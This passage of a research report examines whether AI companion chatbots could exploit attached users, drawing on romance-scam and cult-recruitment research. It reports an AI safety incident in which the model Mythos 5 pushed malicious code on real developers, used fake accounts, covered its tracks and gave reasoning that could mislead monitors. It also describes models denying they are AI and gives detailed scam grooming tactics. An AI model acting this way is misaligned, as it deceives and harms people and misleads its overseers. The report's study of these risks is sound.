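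When Williams and colleagues had their model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They called this "motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute used the same term for closely similar behaviour in Claude Mythos 5, a current and much more capable model.

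### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, sometimes manipulate people without being told to. The clearest case is a test that went wrong at AISI between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 122 runs of a hacking exercise, AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

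In the most serious run, Mythos 5 could not reach the data by the permitted means. It noticed that a machine in the network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found a project there that it took to be the source of the machine's software. The project belonged to people with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 researched them, submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also attempted prompt injection itself, trying to plant instructions for other AI systems to carry out. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

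AISI had left internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, a mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended solution. In the blog post *Incident Report*, the programmer Willison (2026) described AISI as having accidentally attacked other companies with the safety filters turned off. That description is fair, but it leaves out that AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, and that in some runs the agent went beyond its permitted limits even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Constantin quotes Anthropic calling this "a serious failure of alignment".

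The maintainer was a stranger to the agent, so no bond was involved. The fake accounts made it look as if other people wanted the code. The agent was pursuing the goal its testers had set, though by means they had not authorised, so this was not scheming. The incident shows that a current model can use deception and social pressure when they seem useful. It can't show whether they would have worked better on someone who was fond of the model.

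AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses in October. In AISI's, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model in simulation from a summary of its work just before the attack. They added increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked every time with sixteen. It usually stopped only when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs with that section.

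Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. Questioning a companion chatbot may therefore not be enough to vet it, because it might correctly answer that exploiting a grieving user is wrong and still do it during a long task.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured carrying on. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but call their evidence for this indirect. Such excuses can mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because it reads an argument that nobody will get hurt.

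They ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. These rates measure attacks on software, which sometimes involved deceiving a person, so they do not show how often a chatbot would manipulate its user.

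### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better in these scenarios, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Both rates were well below those of the newer models, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from suspecting a test.

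A model can look worse than it is if it concludes that the people and websites it encounters are fake, because it may then do things it would not do to real ones. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. The researchers still recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, partly because some models also call their surroundings simulated in real use, as Mythos 5 did in July with a real maintainer.

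Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built tests that models could not reliably tell from real use, and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research. This result is more reassuring than good behaviour in an obvious test, but the tests covered models working as research assistants.

The problem would be worse with a scheming model, because it would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. A companion chatbot's history with its user could help it tell whether it was being tested, since a year of evening conversations, with their repetitions, typing errors and unfinished quarrels, is much harder to fake than a software project. Such a model may therefore have its best evidence that no tester is watching when it talks to an attached user. This is speculation, but if it is right, good behaviour in a ten-minute test with an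 invented user would be weak evidence of how the model would treat a real user after a thousand conversations.

Even a test that the model mistook for real use would show only how the model behaves, not how it affects the user. Gausen points out that influence depends on who the user is, how long they have been talking to the chatbot and where the system is used. Researchers can write a simulated user who trusts and obeys a chatbot, but the result then depends on what they wrote. Measuring the effect on people requires experiments with human participants, such as Google DeepMind's study of manipulation.

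None of the tests described here involved a scheming model exploiting an emotionally attached user. Zhan and colleagues tested a hostile chatbot on real people, but those people had no bond with it. The dependent users in the study by Williams and colleagues were only descriptions given to another model. A direct test would need a model trained to exploit people who were already attached to a chatbot, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve it unless the model's requests were harmless.

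## Romance scams, run by people and by language models

Romance scammers build a bond with someone over weeks or months and then use it to take as much money as they can. An ethics board would stop researchers from doing the same. The victims believe they are dealing with a person, so the evidence applies to chatbots only by analogy, but many of them have given up a great deal for someone they had never met.

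### How the scam works

In older romance scams, the scammer invents an emergency and asks for money, while in romance-baiting he steers the victim into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) describe three stages of romance-baiting: hook, line and sinker. They interviewed five scam victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work.

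Workers make first contact, the hook, by messaging strangers in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number, or by setting up dating profiles with identity documents they have bought. In the first few conversations they find out the person's job, family background, daily schedule and investing experience. They drop anyone who has little money, seldom replies or keeps raising doubts. They persuade the others to move to an encrypted app, and sometimes to delete their dating apps as proof that they are serious. Victims need little judgement at this stage, because the workers have not yet asked for anything worth refusing, but changing apps takes them away from a platform that might have intervened.

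The line is the long stage in which the worker builds trust. He writes every day, at times when the victim is usually free or feeling low, and mirrors the victim's interests and values. The scammers' playbook includes instructions to turn concern into small orders, such as to put the phone down and eat, or to "go to bed obediently". The victim gets used to obeying while the orders are still kind. The worker invents a tragic past so that the victim will want to protect him, and talks of a shared home so that the victim has a future to lose. He mentions money only in passing. He might break off to take a call from a "client", or say that he bought his watch with investment profits, so that his later advice seems informed.

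At the sinker stage, a senior operator takes over the account and moves the victim to a fake trading platform. The victim puts in a small sum, sees a profit and can often withdraw real money, so a sensible test of the platform fails to expose the scam. The operator then presses for larger and more urgent deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the platform requires fees or shows an error, and one more payment can look like the cheapest way to recover everything already paid in.

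Caution does not always protect people. One victim described to Gressel and colleagues refusing to invest and telling the scammer it was risky. The scammer praised this caution and apologised for any discomfort. Then he asked for help managing his own account, which cost the victim nothing, and began to talk about moving to the same city.

### How much victims lose

Americans reported losing $929 million to confidence and romance fraud in 2025, 38% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau received 23,159 complaints, so the average loss was about $40,000. People aged 60 or over filed 44% of the complaints and lost 63% of the money.

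This category also includes "grandparent" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. It probably misses much romance-baiting, because the FBI counts fake cryptocurrency investments separately. Those fake investments cost Americans $7.2 billion, more than any other kind of fraud. Some victims met the scammer on a dating app and others answered an advertisement or a text message, but the report does not separate the two groups.

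The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), reported that romance-scam losses rose by 22% in 2025, to "$1.48 million". This is evidently a misprint for billion, since Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives the figure in its title as the agency's total for the first nine months alone. *I want to cry, I want to vomit*, an Associated Press feature by Linderman (2026), uses FTC data showing that more than 49,000 people lost $1.3 billion over the year. The two annual totals may differ because the data were extracted at different times.

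The FTC also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, which must be a median, because $1.48 billion in losses at that average would mean more than 700,000 victims. The Associated Press figures imply an average of about $26,500. A minority of victims therefore lose very large sums while the typical victim loses far less, so extreme compliance is unusual even among people whom a scammer has persuaded to pay.

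Most victims never report what happened. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. The agency also collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown. The 4.8% figure can't be used to scale 49,000 up to the total number of Americans who lost money to romance scams, because it covers frauds of every kind and size. Someone who has lost a house deposit has more reason to complain than someone who has lost $30, but embarrassment about a romance scam is a reason to keep quiet.

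Surveys avoid this problem but tend to measure something else. In 2026, AARP, an organisation for older people, surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 50 and over. Nearly one in ten had been approached romantically online by someone who went on to ask for money or suggest investing in cryptocurrency. That figure counts everyone the scammers asked, including those who refused.

### Who becomes a victim, and why some keep paying

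There is less evidence than one might expect that loneliness makes people fall for romance scams, though it is the usual explanation. In a 2014 study, the psychologists Tom Buchanan and Monica Whitty gave questionnaires to online daters and to members of a support site for victims. People who idealised romantic partners were more likely to have been victims, but loneliness did not predict who had been a victim. In a larger comparison that Whitty published in 2018, victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women, and scored higher than non-victims on impulsiveness and on a disposition to addiction.

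Both studies questioned people after the fraud, and the fraud may have changed their answers. But scammers seem to think that loneliness matters, since Gressel and colleagues list it among the signs that workers look for. The two findings are compatible, because if most people who answer strangers on a dating site are somewhat lonely, loneliness will not distinguish the victims from the other daters. So the loneliest chatbot users are not necessarily the easiest to steer. Those who idealise their companion may be at greater risk, and it is easy to idealise a companion with no visible faults.

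The main thing to explain is why some people keep paying after others have warned them and they have found evidence of the scam themselves. Linderman describes one such case. Jean Booth was 43, divorced and newly out of work when a man calling himself Donnie, who said he was a soldier serving abroad, wrote to her on a dating site in January 2025. Over 237 days and 10,449 messages, she sent him more than $90,000.

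Booth checked his story several times. A friend who worked in information security looked into him and found almost nothing, which she thought natural for a man in special operations. In April, a paid image search led Booth to his photographs on the page of a married woman she did not know. He said somebody was using his pictures. A day later he asked for almost $9,000. She demanded a timestamped photograph, he told her she was "spiraling", and she sent the money. Two days later she drove to an address he had once given her and found another woman who thought she was his girlfriend. Booth joined a support group for victims in May but did not make her last payment to him until August. At some point she also reported him to the police.

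Affection was only part of the reason. By late April she had stopped looking for somewhere to live because he had promised her a house, so if he did not exist, she would soon be homeless. He treated every question as an insult. "How can you love a man and not believe him?" he asked, and she apologised and paid. She began to avoid the friends and sisters who called him a scammer. He also kept telling her that he would be home soon.

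Researchers have described most of this before. Whitty interviewed victims and compared the repeated promise of a meeting to the near wins that keep gamblers playing. A 2018 study by Cassandra Cross and colleagues, based on interviews with 21 Australian victims, found that scammers enforced their demands for money with methods of psychological abuse known from violent relationships. Ally Armeson, who heads the organisation FightCybercrime, has worked with 880 victims, many of them victims of romance scams. She told Linderman that leaving can seem worse to them than staying, because they have nothing outside the scam.

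Booth's case suggests that the third link in the chain set out at the beginning of this report is too strict. It requires that the user either not notice that the chatbot has turned against them or explain it away, and the rough sum counts only people who don't notice. Booth did notice, and texted Donnie before her first payment that part of her had known the whole time. A user who half believes that something has gone wrong with a companion might still comply, and the sum would not count them.

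But she is one person, whom a news agency chose because her story was striking, and warnings do seem to stop many others. The FBI runs an operation to find and warn victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. In 2025 it notified 3,780 people, 78% of whom had not known they were being defrauded. The bureau estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each, but does not report how many kept paying after the warning. Victims are also more likely to listen to a federal agent than to a sister, and those who have to give up a trading platform may find it easier than those who have to give up a fiancé.

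### Language models inside the scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues studied how much of this work a language model could take over. They mapped the jobs of about 300 staff in one division in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and staffing data that personnel officers confirmed. Workers on the hook and line stages made up 87% of the staff. The other 13% managed them, ran the sinker stage, laundered the money and maintained the technology.

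The abstract generalizes this to "87% of scam labor", but one division is not enough evidence for that claim. The general pattern has better support, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs between groups of staff. Most of the work is typing, much of it scripted. New workers learn it in a few weeks, often with no experience and under threat of violence.

By the end of 2024, scammers were routinely using language models. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from then on had used ChatGPT every day, 30 of them through software that hides a user's location. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared the Chinese government was watching. Workers would paste in a victim's latest messages and ask ChatGPT to write a reply, rewrite a rough draft in the tone of an upper-class professional, or translate into a language they did not speak. Gangs also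 routinely used software that swaps faces during short video calls, which let them pass the check a wary victim is most likely to ask for.

The researchers found the 34 scam workers through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample is not random. But all 34 reported the same habit, so it is probably widespread. The FBI linked only 626 romance complaints and $19 million of losses to AI in 2025, about 2% of the category. Those figures are probably far too low, because victims cannot see scammers pasting text into a chatbot.

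None of the insiders described a scam that a model ran from beginning to end. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than access to the models. They also said that managers would not trust a machine with the final stage, where one mistake could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation of the earlier stages as prices fall and police raid more compounds. The incentives favour this, but the evidence for it consists of predictions by people in the trade.

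### An AI partner against a human one

The same researchers then tested whether a model could build the trust by itself. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, and nobody told the volunteers that either was a machine. The conversations were friendly, not romantic. Thirty-two people began and 22 finished.

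The agent ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. Each morning it received a persona, an agenda for the day, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. Other software broke its replies into short bursts, added delays and typing errors, and took it offline at night. After a long silence, it could send the first message if a second model judged that the volunteer would welcome one.

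The agenda came from scammers' playbooks. On the fourth day, the persona claimed to be ill to draw sympathy. On the fifth, it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh, it asked the volunteer to install and review the app. The human partners followed a similar plan and also ended by recommending an app.

The volunteers trusted the AI more than the person, as measured by an overall score that combined several questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest in emotional trust and sense of connection. The difference in reliability was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Volunteers also sent the AI between 70% and 80% of all their messages, and one called talking to it "almost addictive".

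About 46% of participants installed the app the AI asked them to install, and 18% installed the one the human asked for, or roughly ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but they don't report the counts or a statistical test. Whether it is significant depends on how many people installed both apps, which they also don't report.

Only the volunteers who installed one partner's app but not the other's provide information about which partner was more persuasive. If the two partners were equally persuasive, each of these volunteers would be equally likely to have obeyed either one. An exact test gives the probability, p, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, then six people obeyed only the AI and nobody obeyed only the human, so p is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If none of the four obeyed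 the AI, the split is ten to four, and p is 0.18.

| Obeyed both | Only the AI | Only the human | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

Only the first row is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The overlap is probably large, because some people will install anything anyone suggests, but a single person who obeyed the human and refused the AI would raise the p-value above 0.05.

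The AI and human partners also asked for different things, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. The AI recommended a productivity app that its persona had supposedly worked on, so installing it was a favour to a friend. The human recommended a puzzle app under another pretext. Some of the gap may come from differences in the apps and pretexts.

Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the human partners were not much like scammers, either. The partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary work duties, whereas a worker in a scam compound has months of practice and a quota to meet. The trust result shows that an attentive, carefully built agent did better than briefly trained amateurs, but it doesn't show that the agent would do better than a professional. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, though, and a current one might well do better.

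The request was also harmless, and the volunteers had good reason to think so because both partners introduced themselves as members of the study team. Installing an app for a researcher near the end of a university study is easy to agree to, so it is weak evidence that the same people would have sent money.

The most important gap in the evidence on whether a bond raises compliance is that both partners spent a week on friendship before making the request, so nobody can say how many of the ten would have installed the app for a polite stranger. The published results also compare the two partners without showing whether the people who trusted the AI most were more likely to do what it asked.

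The volunteers may not have been fully convinced that the AI was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues put this down to hindsight. But even in hindsight the volunteers would have needed clues, and some had voiced doubts during the week. One asked the partner whether it was using AI to write its answers, and was satisfied when it said it was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful and the conversation went on. These volunteers explained away the evidence much as Booth did, though they had far less at stake.

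### Why the safeguards did not respond

AI developers expect their models to admit to being AI when asked. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the agent's instructions, which included not revealing that it was an AI. They asked each model five questions, 20 times each. Some were direct, such as whether it was a bot, and one included the claim that using AI to deceive people is unethical. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts, so a suspicious victim who asked would have received a false answer and might have been reassured by it.

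The researchers also tested three content filters, programs that scan messages for harmful material. Because they could not ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each lasting seven days and covering only the hook and the line. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6%. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake, so the filters had correctly caught none of the 250 dialogues. In one case, a filter had labeled an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

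Two of these filters were built to catch abuse and also missed every tax and online-shopping scam the researchers tried, so their results on romance-baiting are not very informative. Llama Guard is a more useful comparison because it caught 97.6% of the tax scams, which use threats and deadlines, and about three-quarters of the shopping scams, but none of the romance-baiting. A week of kind messages contains nothing for such a filter to detect, and a filter strict enough to flag them would also flag messages in most friendships. Only a system that followed the whole conversation, from sudden intimacy to a request for money, would have much evidence of a scam.

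A hijacked companion chatbot would be even harder to catch this way, because it normally sends warm messages and only the request would be unusual.

### What carries over to chatbots

Scams show that people will make large sacrifices for a partner they know only through text. Hardly anyone would send a stranger $9,000 for his travel papers, and Booth presumably would not have sent it to Donnie on the first day. She sent it after three months of messages. But besides creating a bond, those messages led her to believe, at least some of the time, that a soldier was stranded and that a small girl needed looking after. Someone who believed that might send money without being in love.

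Some scams cause large losses without involving affection. In tech support scams, the caller poses as a company's technician and frightens people about their computer or bank account. The FBI recorded losses of $2.1 billion from these scams in 2025, or about $45,000 per complaint, which is slightly more than for romance fraud. Fear and false authority can evidently produce losses just as large, so a large loss does not prove that an emotional bond caused it. These averages cover only people who complained, so they do not show which approach works on a larger share of the people scammers contact.

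Scammers select their victims, which is another reason for care in applying their success rates to chatbot users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang writes to 100,000 people, keeps talking to the 100 who seem richest and least sceptical, and gets money from 20. A fifth of the people who formed a bond paid, but the gang had picked them because they looked likely to pay. The same rate would not hold for ordinary users who have grown fond of a chatbot, because nobody screened them for wealth or gullibility. However, an attacker who could read their chats might screen them after they had become attached.

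The hand-off from worker to manager is the nearest real-life parallel to a hijacker inheriting someone's bond with a chatbot. Insiders described the hand-off as normal practice, so the person who asks for the money is often not the person who earned the victim's trust. The name, photographs and chat history stay the same, and the victim pays. The match is imperfect because the worker was dishonest too and had been preparing the victim for the manager's request, whereas a hijacker would have to bring up money in a relationship that had never been about it.

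The largest difference is that scam victims think they have found a human being. Much of what they pay for is a future with that person, such as a house or a wedding. A chatbot's user knows they will never meet it in person, so it cannot credibly promise them that future, though it can still threaten to disappear or claim to be suffering.

Booth's later experience makes even this difference less clear. After Donnie, another man messaged her, and when she accused him of being a scammer, he admitted it. He gave her what he said was his real name, they began to write every day, and he promised never to ask her for money. In October he asked for some to stock a market stall with shoes, and three days later she sent him $400. Linderman reports that her friends had warned her about him too. She paid even though she knew he had made his living as a scammer, but he was still a man she might one day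 have met.

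## Studies of recruitment and control in cults

Some sociologists who studied new religions in the 1960s and 1970s watched recruitment as it happened, so they could count the people who left as well as those who joined. Research on romance scams begins with the victims and provides little information about the people who walked away. The religious groups also asked for more than money, and members gave up careers, moved into shared houses and sometimes married people they had never met. Most of these sociologists prefer the term "new religious movement" because "cult" has become an insult.

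### Friends first, doctrine later

The best-known study, *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), followed a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. The paper disguised the group's name, but it was the Unification Church in its early days in America. Newspapers later called its members Moonies, after its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon. Lofland and Stark observed the group closely from early 1962 to mid-1963 and interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had taken an interest but never joined. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts and had complete histories for 15.

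"Becoming a World-Saver" (Lofland and Stark, 1965) concludes that a convert must meet seven conditions. Four concern the person's life before joining: lasting frustration, a habit of seeing problems in religious terms, a search for a new faith, and a turning point such as failing at college or losing a job. The other three concern relationships. The person forms a bond with a member and has no outside tie strong enough to prevent conversion. To become an active worker for the group, the person must also spend time with members every day.

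People usually formed a bond with someone in the group before they came to believe its message. The missionary who brought the group to America had lived in its founder's house because she enjoyed his company, and only later decided that his message was true. A graduate student turned his life over to the missionary and was still working through his objections weeks later. Lofland and Stark wrote that conversion "was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Some people therefore did a great deal for the group before they fully agreed with it.

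Daily contact seems to have led converts to act on their beliefs. The first five American converts professed belief for many months but gave the group little. They committed their money and time only after the missionary moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from where two others lived. Another woman resisted for 11 months before leaving her own apartment for the group's shared house. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication.

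Every complete history fitted the model, but this is weak evidence because Lofland and Stark had built the model from the same few people. According to an encyclopedia entry by Breschel, Lofland later maintained that he had never meant it for wider use. The part about relationships has held up better than the rest. In *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies of other groups and singled out emotional bonds and intensive interaction.

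In *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark recalls that people who had joined for their friends later said they had joined for the doctrine. He and Lofland knew otherwise only because they had observed these converts before they joined. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that asks people years later why they did something.

Stark and William Bainbridge used a larger dataset on the Mormon Church, drawn from records of how missionaries' meetings with outsiders turned out. The blog post *Networks and Religion* (2014) gives the results they published in 1980. Missionaries who went door to door converted 0.1% of the people they approached. The rate was 7% or 8% when a member referred them to someone, and close to 50% when a Mormon friend or relative hosted the meeting at home. The church's magazine advised members to make friends with outsiders before discussing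 religion.

The 500-fold difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of the personal tie alone, because the 50% includes only people who had already agreed to meet missionaries at a friend's house. If one friend in 25 accepted such an invitation, 2% of all friends would convert, a 20-fold increase. Members probably also invited the friends they thought most receptive.

Other movements recruited similarly. In a 1980 study by David Snow and colleagues, every group but one found more than half its members through friends and relatives. The exception was the Hare Krishna movement, which made members cut their outside ties and so had to look for recruits in public places. But these shares are based only on people who joined, not on the friends and relatives who declined.

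### Theories of coercive control

Psychiatrists and psychologists have paid more attention to what groups do to people after first contact. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme of forced political re-education. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he drew eight themes from their accounts and offered them as a test for any environment that people suspect of brainwashing:

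- Milieu control: the group limits what people read and hear, and whom they talk to.
- Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or fated.
- The demand for purity: everything is either pure or corrupt, and members must keep striving to be pure.
- The cult of confession: members must reveal private thoughts and faults.
- The "sacred science": the doctrine is beyond question.
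- Loading the language: stock phrases take the place of thought.
- Doctrine over person: when a member's own experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience must be wrong.
- The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist.

The psychologist Margaret Singer applied similar ideas to religious and therapy groups. She chaired a task force for the American Psychological Association (APA). *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986) defines a cult by its methods as well as its members' devotion. The methods include isolating members from friends and family, weakening them physically, applying group pressure, controlling information, and promoting total dependence and a fear of leaving.

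Singer later reduced her theory to six conditions. The group keeps recruits unaware that it is changing them step by step, controls their time and surroundings, and makes them feel powerless. It also punishes their old habits, rewards new ones, and maintains a closed system of logic that allows no criticism.

Steven Hassan, a former Unification Church member who became a counsellor, developed the "BITE" model, which groups cults' methods into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. He built on Lifton's work and presents Lifton's themes in *Robert Jay Lifton’s Eight Criteria of Thought Reform (Brainwashing, Mind Control)*.

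All three schemes are useful checklists, but none measures how strongly people respond to each method. They also set no threshold for how many items a group must meet, and a strict monastery or army training camp would meet several.

### What a chatbot could copy

A chatbot could easily reproduce some items on these lists. Lofland and Stark's intensive interaction meant that members were available every day and even every hour, as a chatbot is. Flattery is also easy to reproduce. Members at one church event told the sociologist Eileen Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and at another they gave her a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend", according to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984). Members spent a great deal of time making sure that guests were never alone, whereas a chatbot can attend to millions of people at once.

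Users confide in chatbots without any rule requiring confession. A long relationship also naturally produces a private vocabulary of pet names and shared jokes. This would become loaded language in Lifton's sense only if the phrases served to stop the user from thinking, for example if a companion had a fond name for the user's "doubting moods".

Physical control is much harder for a chatbot. It can keep someone talking until three in the morning and discourage him from seeing his brother, but it can't force him to stay up, stop his brother from visiting, lock him in or take his wages.

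Group pressure may be the most important part of cult control that chatbots lack. *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia entry on thought reform, lists an organised peer group as one of four features that distinguish coercive persuasion from ordinary training. In the review *Networks and Religion*, Everton explains that groups are so effective partly because when a person's friends all know each other, they can watch him and gossip about his lapses, and he risks losing all of them at once.

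People may go along with such pressure without sharing the belief. Everton describes a survey from 1979–80 in which 41% of Black Americans in the rural South attended church a few times a month, compared with 21% of those outside the South. The researchers attributed this to some people going just often enough to keep their standing in the community. A user alone with a chatbot has no such standing to protect, unless he joins one of the online groups that form around chatbot personas.

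A chatbot can copy much of what draws people into a cult, but less of what keeps them there. A member who leaves a communal group may lose his home, job, spouse and friends in a day, while someone who deletes an app may grieve but still has the rest of his life.

### How many people joined, and how many stayed

Barker tested how well the Unification Church's methods worked on people who were fully exposed to them. A member had invited her to study the church. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that they took about two years to agree on terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of British members. She lived in church centres for days or weeks at a time and interviewed a random sample of members, usually for eight hours or more. According to BRIN, an archive of British data on religion, she also collected questionnaires from 224 members and 217 people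 who had attended workshops.

Barker then tracked more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop near London in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator's review, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible".

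The psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 guests at the church's American workshops at about the same time. About 9% joined, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers. The two studies used different methods in different countries, so their agreement is good evidence that most people who spend a weekend with skilled, flattering recruiters do not join.

But the figures also suggest that the church's methods had some power. Few employers or charities could invite 1,000 people for a weekend and have 40 of them working full time two years later, for little or no pay. The guests had volunteered to come, though, and some may already have been looking for a life like this. Nobody randomly assigned similar guests to a weekend without the flattery and constant company, so we can't separate the two explanations. In *Religious Movements*, a review of the field, Barker (1986) calls the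 shortage of control groups perhaps the field's most serious weakness.

Galanti (1984), an anthropologist, describes in *Brainwashing and the Moonies* a three-day workshop she attended in California under an assumed identity. She expected brainwashing but found none of the techniques she had in mind. However, she was struck by how much the members' subtle social methods influenced her, even though she knew why she was there.

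### The dispute over brainwashing

Barker's 1986 review describes a dispute in which psychologists and psychiatrists tended to see cult members as victims of mind control, while sociologists tended to see them as people who had chosen an unusual life. There were exceptions on both sides.

Each side had reason to distrust the other's evidence. Those who believed in brainwashing relied heavily on former members, especially people who had been through "deprogramming", in which relatives paid someone to kidnap a member and hold him until he renounced the group. Former members who left voluntarily condemned their groups much less. The sociologists depended on the movements for access, and some attended conferences that the Unification Church paid for. Critics called Barker an apologist for cults, although she testified in court both for and against the church.

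The idea of brainwashing also risks being circular. If the only sign of brainwashing is a strange belief, no evidence could count against the claim. Robbins, in *Constructing Cultist “Mind Control”*, goes further and argues that the accusation of brainwashing hid the real conflict over the threat these movements posed to established norms and institutions.

The APA rejected the task-force report in 1987, after two outside experts and two members of the responsible board had reviewed it. In a memo of 11 May, it told Singer's group that the report lacked "scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" (American Psychological Association, 1987). Singer's group had conceded in the report that no reliable data existed to compare how often people came to harm in cults and in society at large.

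People have often cited the memo as proof that psychologists rejected the whole theory of mind control. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* disputes this reading. The memo rejected one report, and the American Psychological Association (APA) avoided taking sides elsewhere. Earlier that year, it had withdrawn from a court brief that criticised the brainwashing theory. In a 1989 account of the case, the APA explained that withdrawing did not mean it endorsed the opposite view or would never support the brief's position.

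Most scholars of new religions now reject the strong claim that a group can override an ordinary person's will. There is much better support for the weaker claim that affection, constant company and isolation make some people more likely to join and stay. Barker herself doubted that either outside control or free choice alone could explain membership. In the late 1990s the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tried to keep the term "brainwashing" in use by applying it to members who had come to find leaving unbearable. Other sociologists still objected to the term, but his version at least fits the fact that most guests never joined.

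### Few converts, extreme commitment

Recruiters mostly failed, but when they succeeded, the consequences could be extreme. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of Jim Jones, the leader of the People's Temple, died with him at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. Most took cyanide, in a ritual they had rehearsed several times.

Jonestown is less clear evidence of obedience than people often assume. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, members squirted poison into babies' mouths, and guards shot several people who tried to escape. Barker also notes that the People's Temple differed from other new religions in important ways. Campaigners against cults had not mentioned it in their literature before 1978.

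A bond that sways very few people can still lead those few to give up almost everything, so Barker's 90% should not reassure us, even though Jonestown was not typical. If attachment to a chatbot worked in the same way, the risk to any one user would be small, but the harm could be grave for the few who complied or for the people around them.

Experiments can easily miss a strong effect that occurs in only a few people. Suppose 4% of people would respond strongly to a manipulative chatbot. An experiment with 22 volunteers, the number who completed the week of texting run by Gressel and colleagues, would have a 41% chance of including none of them (0.96²² ≈ 0.41). If the share were 0.1%, as for the Mormons' door-to-door visits, an experiment would need about 3,000 volunteers to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person. An average effect close to zero in a small trial would therefore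 be only weak reassurance.

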